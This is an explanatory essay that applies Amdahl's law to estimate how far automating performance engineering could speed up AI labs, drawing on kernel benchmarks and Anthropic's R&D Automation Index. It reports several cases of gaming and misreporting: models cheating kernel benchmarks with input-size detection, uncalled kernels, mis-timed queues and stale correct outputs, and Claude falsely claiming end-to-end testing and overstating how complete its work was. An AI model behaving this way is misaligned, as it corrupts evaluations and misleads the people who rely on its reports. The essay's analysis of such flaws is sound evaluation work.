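# How much automating performance engineering alone could speed up AI research

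## What does Amdahl's law say about a lab that automates one kind of work?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering that gives the speedup of a whole job when only one part of it gets faster. People who study AI development use it to estimate how much faster a lab would produce better AI if AI systems took over one kind of work there. Here, that work is performance engineering, which means making a lab's code run faster, or on less hardware, without changing its results.

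An AI lab here means an organisation that trains large models like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. *When AI builds itself* describes how AI speeds up work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It divides building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. A typical experiment trains a fairly small model with a change to the method to see whether it helps. Training and experiments run on GPUs and similar chips, which do many calculations at once.

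Performance engineering belongs mostly to the engineering side, and much of it concerns kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other AI chip. Training a model repeats a few such operations over and over, so speeding up one kernel saves time throughout the run. An engineer measures where the chip spends its time and then changes the code. The engineer might reorder the steps so that numbers arrive from memory before the arithmetic units need them, or merge two operations so that the chip doesn't have to store the intermediate result. Then the engineer times the new version, keeps it if it is faster, and tries something else.

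A computer can check nearly every iteration of that loop by running the old and new programs on the same inputs, comparing their outputs and timing them. Chips round their numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so somebody has to set a tolerance. The comparison also covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Even so, the check takes minutes and requires little judgement. Anthropic relies on this in a test it repeats with every model release, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A researcher choosing between two lines of work has no comparable check and may not learn for months whether the choice was a good one.

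Suppose a person would need ten hours to rewrite a kernel so that it runs twice as fast, and an AI system does the same in one hour. The task speedup, s, is ten, and this is the number to use when applying Amdahl's law to the staff of a lab. The kernel's twofold speedup also matters, but through what the lab can do with the chip time it saves.

### The formula

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued against a popular view that computers could advance only by joining many processors together. He reported that about 40% of the instructions in real production runs went on "housekeeping", the moving and managing of data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve it but was very unlikely to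 cut it to a third. Housekeeping steps seemed to have to happen one after another, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. The lower figure follows if housekeeping falls from 40 units in every 100 to 20 and everything else takes no time, because the job then finishes in a fifth of the time. Amdahl therefore considered effort spent on parallel speed wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

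The 1967 paper contains no formula. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote one down from a simple time budget, and the same steps work for a lab. Let the whole of the lab's work take one unit of time before automation. A share f of that time goes on performance engineering and the rest, 1 − f, on everything else. Now performance engineering gets s times faster. Its part of the budget shrinks from f to f/s, the other part stays as it was, and the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speedup is the old total divided by the new one:

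speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup rises towards a cap of 1/(1 − f), the most the lab can gain even if the automated work takes no time.

Suppose a lab has 100 weeks of staff work, 15 of which are performance engineering. If AI does that part ten times as fast, it takes 1.5 weeks, the total falls to 86.5, and the lab works 100/86.5 = 1.16 times as fast. If AI does it instantly, the total falls by only another 1.5 weeks, to 85, and the speedup is 1.18.

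A program on a single processor runs its steps one after another, but people in a lab work side by side, so the 1.18 figure holds only if the people who used to spend 15 weeks on kernels now help with the other 85 weeks of work. If they couldn't help with any of it, that work would take as long as before, and the lab would gain nothing however quickly the kernels improved.

| Share f | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Cap, 1/(1 − f) |
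|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the upper rows of the table, raising s beyond 10 barely increases the overall speedup. In the bottom row, where f is 90%, a tenfold speedup of the automated work reaches only a little more than half of the cap, because that work still takes 9 of the original 100 units of time, almost as much as the 10 units for everything else. Raising s further has little effect once s is much larger than f/(1 − f), which is 0.18 when f is 15% and 9 when f is 90%. Automating one kind of work can double a lab's pace only if that work took up at least half of the staff's time.

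### The argument about AI research

Applied to AI labs, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI does performance engineering s times faster than staff did, and s may be as large as one likes.
2. Before automation, performance engineering took a small share f of the lab's work.
3. The lab needs its kinds of work in fixed proportions: so much tuning of code, so much planning and so much review for each unit of research.
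4. Faster code leaves the remaining work as it was, so that people need as long for it as before.
5. Therefore the lab's research goes at most 1/(1 − f) times faster, which for a small f is barely faster at all.

If AI is worse at performance engineering than assumed, the conclusion still holds, because a smaller s only leaves the lab further below the cap. The argument can fail if the estimate of f is wrong, if the proportions of work are not fixed, or if faster code changes other parts of the research.

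The same reasoning holds for any value of f, but raising f from 5% to 30% raises the maximum overall speedup from 1.05x to 1.43x. Because f is the share of staff time spent on performance engineering before automation, similar-sounding figures can mislead. For instance, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. That figure covers every kind of work, so it is little help in estimating how many hours people once spent on kernels.

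Assuming that researchers need different kinds of work in fixed proportions is a stronger assumption than it seems. Kwa (2026), of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, works through the strict case for coding in general. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and everything else is a hard bottleneck, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double the amount of code they produce, because they would have no use for more. This is the 50% row of the table. But people may well choose a different mix of work once one kind becomes much faster.

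Gustafson made that objection to Amdahl's law in its original setting, parallel computing, using results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics simulations there had serial parts of only 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's group reported speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 by enlarging the problems and comparing the results with the time one processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. Gustafson wrote that nobody outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on bigger and bigger machines. Users with more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part of the job grows while start-up, loading and the other serial parts stay about the same.

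The two formulas are consistent. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) shows that Gustafson's can be rewritten as Amdahl's, with a share that changes as the machine grows. In the lab with 100 weeks of work, suppose the staff still spend 15 weeks on performance engineering after it becomes ten times faster. In 100 weeks they now do what used to take 235, made up of 150 weeks of performance engineering and 85 of everything else. That is a speedup of 2.35, and performance engineering makes up 64% of the work when counted at the old rates. Whether 2.35 or Amdahl's 1.16 is closer to the truth depends on whether ten times as much tuning is ten times as useful to the research. A physicist who bought the machine to refine the grid wants the extra computation. For a lab, the tenth improvement to a kernel is probably much less useful than the first, in which case the speedup lies between the two figures.

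Faster code can also shorten the remaining work. Suppose that 20 of the 85 remaining weeks are spent waiting for experiments to finish, and that better kernels halve the wait. The total drops from 85 weeks to 75 and the overall speedup rises from 1.18 to 1.33, even though AI has automated only performance engineering. Automation can also lengthen the remaining work. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation and reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as AI pushed more code through the company. If reviewing machine-written kernels added three weeks to the example, the tenfold speedup of performance engineering would produce an overall speedup of 1.12 instead of 1.16.

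### What exactly goes faster

"Speeding up AI research" can mean several quantities, and one improvement moves them by different amounts.

Researcher uplift is the number of times faster staff would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Kwa defines it as a speedup of researchers in all their activities, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls the same thing serial labour acceleration in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary on a productivity figure that Anthropic published for its Mythos model. The 1.18 in the worked example is an uplift of this kind because, with fixed proportions, finishing the same mix of work in 85 weeks instead of 100 is equivalent to working 1.18 times faster at everything.

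Redwood Research separates this from several similar measures. Having X times as many employees is worth much less than having the same employees work X times faster. The share of work that AI does is an even less reliable guide, because depending on how one counts, AI can do 90% of the work while giving far less than a tenfold uplift. The bottom row of the table gives a cap of 10 for a 90% share, but that is a share of the time people spent before automation. A count of present-day work can include things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The uplift is also smaller because people spend time learning enough about a task to hand it over.

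Research progress is the rate at which algorithms and methods improve. It depends on both staff and experiment compute, the chip time a lab devotes to research experiments, so an uplift in staff alone speeds it up by less than the size of the uplift. Overall AI progress also depends on how much chip time labs spend on training models. Redwood Research guesses that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. Using a formula that weighs labour against compute, it estimates that a researcher uplift of 4 would make research progress about 2.15 times faster and overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster. The constants are rough guesses, and Redwood Research considers quite different ones plausible.

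With the same constants and no change in experiment compute, the cap of 1.18 on researcher uplift becomes about 1.09 for research progress and 1.06 for overall AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating research and development across one company. If such an assessment found that overall AI progress had doubled in speed, the right cap to compare with that factor of 2 would be 1.06 rather than 1.18.

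## How much performance engineering can AI already do?

Tests of AI on performance engineering nearly always report how much faster the code became, not the task speedup s. Making a kernel run 400 times faster may take an expert an afternoon or a month, depending on how slow the original was. Estimating s requires converting code speedups into hours of human work and judging how much of the job resembles the test.

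### The early benchmarks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the test that most later work builds on. In each of its 250 tasks, a model gets a piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, and has to write a faster version that gives the same output. The best models at the time matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

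METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, describes a cleaned-up version of the test and an agent that makes many more attempts. METR removed 45 tasks. In some, the outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors would swamp them. In others, the output hardly depended on the input, so a program could store the answer instead of computing it. METR then added 14 tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Its agent ran eight attempts at once. Whenever one finished, the agent chose an existing version based on speed and started a new attempt from it, for up to 300 attempts per task.

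With this agent, the best of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) sped up the code by 1.81x on average. The best of the models in the original KernelBench results had managed 1.05x. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out during the study, reached 1.81x alone, and the best result from any model on each task averaged 2.01x. METR spent up to $35 per task on each agent, compared with about $1 in the original study. With o3-mini, the chip time saved covered the cost after the faster code had run for an average of 27 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel.

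METR did not conclude that models could replace kernel engineers. Its agents started from plain, untuned PyTorch code. METR estimated that a leading lab spent about five engineer-years optimising each new model architecture for serving to users, roughly 100,000 times the resources METR's agents used. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel for one of the main operations in language models. They also failed when METR told them to adapt that kernel to new constraints.

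### What has happened since

Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up the training code for a small model. It reports that the average speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The exact multiples are less reliable than they look. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a bug that affected every earlier run of the test. Anthropic had used rented virtual machines without fixing the processor type, so training time depended on which processor each run got. It then repeated the test on a single configuration, with about 30 trials per model.

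| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09x | 30.75x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42x | 60.81x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77x | 50.67x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x |

Mythos Preview therefore has three published results, 42x, 52x and 61x, on what is nominally the same test. The trend holds whichever one is used. The speedup drops at Opus 4.8 because that model usually stopped after one further round of optimisation and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

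Anthropic also has a separate kernel test, in which it counts a 4x speedup as one hour of human work, 200x as eight hours and 300x as 40 hours. Mythos 5's best result was 431x, equivalent to at least 40 hours of human work.

By September Anthropic had stopped running these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them, so the results no longer mattered much to its risk assessment. Before the model's release, METR tested it on a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. METR also judged the model especially strong on work with a clear numerical measure of progress and plentiful feedback, and kernel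 tuning has both.

### From code speedups to s

Estimating s requires both the human time and the AI's time for the same task, and few published cases give both. One that does comes from Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting after another, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, s is between 8 and 12. The company chose the case as an illustration, so the typical speedup is probably smaller. However, one of its employees gives a similar figure, describing models as implementing, testing and evaluating ideas an order of magnitude faster than before.

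Kernel work may look slower when measured by elapsed time. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on kernels from real AI systems, and three of them took a median of 6 to 12 hours per kernel. If a person needed a 40-hour week for the same kernel, s would be between about 3 and 7. But nobody has to sit with the agent while it works. If setting up the task and checking the result took an engineer two hours, the lab would save 38 of 40 staff hours. Measured in staff time, which is what matters for a bound on staff work, s would be 20. Waiting for the agent delays the lab only when other work depends on the kernel.

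All these estimates are rough, but when the share f is small, the lab's overall speedup barely depends on whether s is 5 or 20. It depends more on whether AI can do all of performance engineering at such speeds or only the part that resembles the benchmarks.

### Why headline speedups mislead

A speedup is measured against a baseline, so a slow baseline inflates it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for KernelBench in *KernelBench-Verified*. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores. A PyTorch user can turn them on for ordinary 32-bit numbers with one line of code and a negligible loss of accuracy. KernelBench's baseline left them off, so a model could appear to have written a much faster kernel by calling Nvidia's own matrix library with the Tensor Cores on.

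A second weakness was that KernelBench drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1, so none was negative. One of the tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which gave the correct output and a measured speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that use the same inputs tripled, divided by 100 and with their signs flipped. Flipping the signs caught most shortcuts of this kind.

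With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It was still the best of the seven models, none of which averaged above 1x at any level of difficulty. On chains of several operations, the fairer baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85x. On single operations, the hidden tests had a larger effect, lowering the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the fairer baseline accounted for the rest of the drop.

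The 0.88x average does not measure what a working agent can do. Each model wrote five versions of each kernel without running any of them, so it could not time its code and try again, which is most of what a performance engineer does. The average also includes kernels that a lab would discard. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and on the others an engineer would keep PyTorch's version, which is how METR scored its own test. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63x on the chains of operations. The corrected figures still show how strong the existing software is. *KernelZero* (2026) trains models specifically to write kernels, and its kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU language, also rarely beat PyTorch without calling library routines.

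Small inputs also distort the speedup ratio. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, explains that dozens of tasks had been finishing in microseconds. At that scale, starting the kernel can take longer than running it. Suppose a ReLU task takes 13 microseconds, of which 10 are the launch. A kernel that does the arithmetic twice as fast cuts the total only to 11.5, a speedup of 1.13. A trick that avoids one launch gives a large speedup at this scale but almost none on data of realistic size. The revision enlarged the ReLU input so that the task takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013, and was meant to bring every task in the first two levels to between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

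The same revision lists ways models had cheated. Some wrote a CUDA kernel and never called it. Others had the timer measure one queue of work on the chip while the computation ran on another. One model's code did nothing, but it passed the correctness check because its output memory happened to still hold the reference program's correct answer.

Hardware limits can expose a false speedup even if the trick behind it is unknown. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong with the measurement. An independent benchmark, kernelbench.com, scores results against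 such limits rather than against PyTorch. In a funding request on Manifund, a site for financing projects, the engineer who runs the benchmark reports that Fable 5 merged a whole series of operations into a single kernel 18.7 times as fast as the reference code. The engineer also reports disqualifying several impressive results after audits for cheating.

### A faster kernel in a real system

Comparisons against production software most closely resemble a lab's situation. Oliaro and colleagues tested AI agents on kernels for 47 model architectures, using the kernels that production systems already run as the baseline. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on each kernel for hours, with feedback. Four of the five agents achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times over the production kernels, depending on the agent and the size of the component. This is far better than the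 single-attempt results above, even though the baseline was harder to beat.

Then they put the new kernels back into complete models. Of 110 deployments, 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the software that compiles the model, or crashes on input sizes that had never come up when the kernel ran alone. Some sets of kernels passed every individual check but still broke the model. One image generator produced only texture. After the researchers dropped the faulty kernels, the best agent's average speedup for the whole model was 1.25x.

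Amdahl's law explains part of the shrinkage, this time within the program. If a kernel accounts for 20% of a model's running time and becomes 6.6 times faster, the model runs 1/(0.8 + 0.2/6.6) = 1.20 times as fast. The gains were largest where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, up to 2.2x for an object-detection model. For serving large language models, the rewritten kernels performed within 6% of the production kernels. This is probably the most relevant result, because language models are the leading labs' main product and human experts have already worked hard on those kernels. However, it covers only serving finished models, and training may leave more room for improvement.

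Running the complete model is an automatic check, though a slower one than timing a kernel. Better organisation of the agent also helped a great deal. One entrant, KDA, used the same Claude model as Claude Code but added a planning and review procedure. Even after faulty kernels were removed from both, Claude Code's kernels worked in 6 of the 11 test models, while KDA's worked in all 11.

### Where automatic checks run out

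Training code is harder to check than serving code. METR accepted a kernel if its outputs came within 0.01 of the reference, but noted that real projects also check the complete model's quality and whether training stays stable. Zhang and colleagues found kernels that computed variance, a measure of how spread out numbers are, with a numerically unstable formula: the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For numbers near 1,000 that differ by about 0.01, both terms are close to a million, where 32-bit numbers are about 0.06 apart, so the true variance of around 0.0001 is lost to rounding. A test with well-behaved inputs would never reveal this. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a small consistent error can build up until the model stops improving, perhaps weeks into a run. The sure way to find such an error is to train the model with both the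 old and new kernels, which takes too much compute for an agent to do hundreds of times.

Scale is another gap. KernelBench and METR's version of it run on one GPU, and kernelbench.com's tests on eight connected GPUs were still in preparation when its author asked for funding. Oliaro and colleagues included models spread over up to eight chips, but they point out that a kernel 1.5 times faster on one GPU can still slow the complete model, because it has to fit a schedule in which chips exchange results. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and some faults appear only there. The crashing jobs at Anthropic show that Claude can sometimes find such faults quickly. Anthropic built CoBench to measure this more systematically. It gives a model access to the company's systems as they were at a past moment, with the code, logs and messages of that time, and scores whether the model finds the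 cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

No test of this kind exists for maintainability. Zhang and colleagues treat writing a kernel for one exact input size as legitimate optimisation. Such a kernel can be very fast, but the next engineer who changes the model has to rewrite it. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but that opinion is about the company's code in general, and kernels are among the hardest code to read.

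Somebody also has to choose what to optimise, which the task writers have already done in every benchmark. A profiler shows which kernels take the most time, but the rest of the choice depends on what the lab will do next. A week of tuning is wasted if the researchers drop the architecture a month later, and a trick that saves memory is useless if arithmetic is the bottleneck. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended research tasks that needed this sort of judgement.

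Where there is no automatic check, engineers have to rely on the model's own account of what it did. Anthropic documents a case in which Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't. Mythos 5.1 still often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. So people have to check, and the time this takes lowers s for the work that is hardest to automate.

### How much of the slice goes fast

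The evidence supports an s of roughly 10, perhaps more, in staff hours for rewriting a given kernel or training script against fixed tests, and for tracking down faults that a model can reproduce at will. The value of s is much lower for changes that could affect training stability, problems that appear only at large scale, maintenance, and choosing what to optimize. It may be 2 or 3 where AI writes the first draft and a person checks it, and close to 1 where a person has to wait for a long training run. I know of no study that measures how performance engineers divide their time between work where s is high and work where it is low.

 

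The split between work AI speeds up a lot and work it speeds up less matters more than the exact value of s. Suppose the lab with 100 weeks of work, 15 of them performance engineering, uses AI to do nine of those weeks' work ten times faster and the other six weeks' work twice as fast. The 15 weeks shrink to 0.9 + 3 = 3.9, so s for all performance engineering is about 3.8, and the lab's overall speedup is 100/88.9 = 1.12. If AI doesn't help with the other six weeks, the overall speedup is 1.09. If AI does all 15 weeks of work ten times faster, it is 1.16.

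## How large a share of lab work is performance engineering?

The lab's overall speedup depends mostly on f, but no lab appears to have published a measurement of it. Labs and outside researchers have published job descriptions, staff surveys and ratings of how much work AI leads, which give a rough idea of how large f could be.

### Headcount, hours, waiting time and pay

Suppose a lab has 100 technical staff, ten of whom have the title "performance engineer". By headcount, the share is 10%. But performance engineers also attend meetings, review code and help when training runs crash, so suppose they spend 70% of their time making code faster. The other 90 people also do some tuning, perhaps 5% of their time. Performance engineering then takes up 7% + 4.5% = 11.5% of all staff time, and people with other titles do almost 40% of it.

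The share can be much larger when measured by waiting time. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks from first idea to finished training run, and the run can't start until engineers finish five weeks of kernel work. That work then takes up 25% of the critical path, the chain of steps that decides when the project ends. Writing the kernels instantly would cut the project to 15 weeks if nothing else held it up. If another group needed four of the same five weeks to prepare the data, the project would still take 19 weeks.

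The lab could also weight each hour by pay, as a rough guide to how much that hour contributes. If the ten specialists earn twice as much as everyone else, tuning accounts for about 17% of payroll.

Applying Amdahl's law to a lab's staff requires performance engineering's share of their hours, which is 11.5% in this example, because the formula adds up working time. The critical path better predicts when one project will finish if nobody can switch jobs. The share of pay is more useful in models that let the lab change its mix of work, because the value of an extra hour also matters there.

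The hours also have to come from before automation. At Anthropic, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged until the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of it, Anthropic reports, so timing the company's engineers today would measure work that AI has already changed.

Estimates also differ because people define performance engineering differently. A narrow definition covers only writing kernels. A broad one also includes splitting a training run across thousands of chips, loading data fast enough to keep them busy, and serving finished models cheaply. Redesigning a model so that it needs less arithmetic is research even under the broad definition, because it changes the results. The share also depends on the denominator, since forty performance engineers are 10% of a research staff of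 400 but 2% of a company of 2,000. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a count of AI researchers that excludes people who build products on top of existing models or work in sales, law and marketing. That count is the sensible denominator here because the question is about research.

### What job titles show

Counting performance engineers by job title misses much of the work. Piskala (2026) studied public job descriptions, interview processes and accounts of how leading labs are organised. The paper describes research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers as a continuum of roles with overlapping duties. Labs now expect people in all of these jobs to be skilled in distributed systems and large-scale training and optimisation. Job descriptions show what employers ask for, which may differ from how staff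 spend their time. Still, if most technical staff need these skills, a lab with very few performance engineers could have a fairly large f.

Reports on new models often end with a list of contributors, sometimes grouped by role. Counting the names under headings such as training infrastructure or inference gives a rough headcount share for one model. A name can appear under two headings, and somebody who helped for a week is listed the same way as somebody who worked for a year. People whose experiments failed may not appear at all. Lists from 2023 or 2024 are outdated and describe much smaller labs. Their one advantage is that AI wrote very little of the code at the time.

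A lab could make a better estimate from its own records. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the number and seniority of their researchers, broken down by team. Personnel departments already hold this information, so reporting it would take little work. Chan and colleagues rate the measure moderately to highly sensitive, mostly because it would also cover pay and individual performance. Outsiders could estimate some of the staffing data from LinkedIn profiles. Counting the people on performance and infrastructure teams would narrow the range for f considerably, but it would miss the tuning that researchers do themselves.

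### What people say about their time

The oldest evidence on researchers' time is already dated. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study on Epoch AI's website, describes software engineering as a large part of AI research but does not separate out the work on speed. More recently, Kwa assumed, with substantial uncertainty, that coding takes half of researchers' time, which was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. Performance engineering is mostly coding, so its share, f, could reach 50% only if nearly all coding time went to improving speed.

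Anthropic's staff survey suggests that coding other than performance engineering takes up much of the time. Engineers and researchers reported using Claude most often to fix errors and to understand existing code. The survey measured how people use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence of how they spend their hours. Some debugging is also performance work, such as finding out why a training run has slowed down, but most code has to work before anyone tries to make it fast.

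The same survey shows why the hours staff work today are a poor substitute for the hours they worked before automation. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said that 27% of the work it helped with would not otherwise have been done. Multiplying the two suggests that about 16% of their work was additional. If some of that was tuning programs that previously would have been left untuned, tuning's share of work today overstates its share before automation.

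At the other end, Anthropic calls direction-setting (choosing which problems to work on) a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Taken literally, that leaves more than 90% for everything else, including coding, running experiments, reading results and tuning, so it barely limits f. Anthropic uses the phrase in an argument about the future and gives no measurement.

Tracking researchers' time directly would be more reliable than asking them to remember it. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to recognise what is on a researcher's screen, sort it into activities and report the average and median share of time for each. Someone still has to build the software and address employees' privacy concerns. It would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and it wouldn't show whether an hour of review was easy or exhausting.

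Their suggested categories would also split up performance engineering. Rewriting a kernel would count as writing and debugging code, timing it might count as running experiments, and fixing the cluster's settings would count as infrastructure. To measure f, the software would also have to record the purpose of the work. An AI classifier could probably get this from the descriptions of code changes, since engineers usually say there if a change is meant to reduce running time or memory use.

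### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The most detailed published description of work inside a lab is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation.

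The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 tasks at AI labs. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but Epoch AI found its description of computer researchers too vague to track automation. The right-hand column shows Anthropic's results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
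| 0 | Nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up | |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | More than 64% |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | About 26% |
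| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

The 64% follows from Anthropic's published results that Claude led about 26% of the work and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. In February, Claude led less than 1%.

None of these figures gives f, because a level measures how much AI does on a task, not how long people spend on it. Even a count of the tuning tasks in the sample could be badly misleading, because tasks take different amounts of time. Suppose 1,500 of the 15,000 tasks, or 10%, were performance engineering. If each had taken three times as long as an ordinary task before AI, f would be 25%. If agents now do most of the tuning, so that each task takes a quarter as much staff time as the others, performance engineering would account for less than 3% of hours today. If Anthropic chose the tasks at random, the sample is large enough to estimate a 10%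 share to within about half a percentage point, but that would still be a share of tasks rather than hours.

Performance engineering is also hard to pick out in a list of tasks. Epoch AI's category for running things covers monitoring training runs, operating the hardware and keeping models available to users. Staff who operate the hardware try to keep chips both working and busy, which mixes repairs with performance engineering. Epoch AI considered arranging its list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times. Performance tuning would also have been repeated, since every stage has some slow code.

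Using Claude to rate Claude is the index's main weakness. One model collects the evidence and another assigns the levels, but models from one company may well have the same blind spots. Claude also wrote many of the records. If an agent reports in its summary that a job is finished and an engineer later spends an hour fixing it, the rater may see only the summary.

A modest bias could change the headline figure substantially, because so much work is at level 3. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4 and the rater wrongly moves one in ten of the level 3 tasks up to level 4. A reported 26% would then mean a true figure of about 19%. A constant bias would distort the trend less, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is far too large for an error of this size to explain. But someone would have to check that the bias was the same in both months. A list of tasks from July also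 leaves out any work that staff had stopped doing by then.

Anthropic regards the index as a prototype and plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, giving them the kind of access its own risk assessors have. These evaluators could test the ratings with little effort by having engineers rate a random 400 tasks without seeing Claude's scores, which would give the true share at level 4 to within about five percentage points. If the engineers also estimated how many hours each task would have taken without AI, this would give a direct estimate of f.

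### A low, a middle and a high estimate

None of these sources reports performance engineering separately, so any estimate has to start from assumptions about who does the work. METR's figure of five engineer-years for optimising a new architecture gives a lower bound. If a lab with 500 research and engineering staff introduced two new architectures a year, that work would take ten of its 500 person-years, or 2%. METR's figure covers only serving models to users. Labs also optimise training and experiment code and move software to new kinds of chip, so f is probably at least 5%.

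The table shows three possible labs, each with 100 technical staff. The staff numbers and hours are assumptions. Infrastructure engineers here are people who build and run the training systems but don't specialize in speed. The last row uses the task speedup of about 3.8 from the earlier example, in which AI sped up some tuning work much more than the rest.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
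| Performance specialists | 3, spending 70% of their time on speed | 10, spending 70% | 20, spending 80% |
| Infrastructure engineers | 20, spending 10% | 30, spending 15% | 40, spending 25% |
| Researchers and others | 77, spending 1% | 60, spending 5% | 40, spending 10% |
| Share f | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Cap, 1/(1 − f) | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Speedup with s = 3.8 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

The low case fits a lab that mostly uses other people's software. Its staff start from PyTorch and published kernels, and three specialists handle whatever those can't do. The low case also fits the narrow definition of performance engineering, which counts only kernel work and excludes the time engineers spend distributing jobs across machines.

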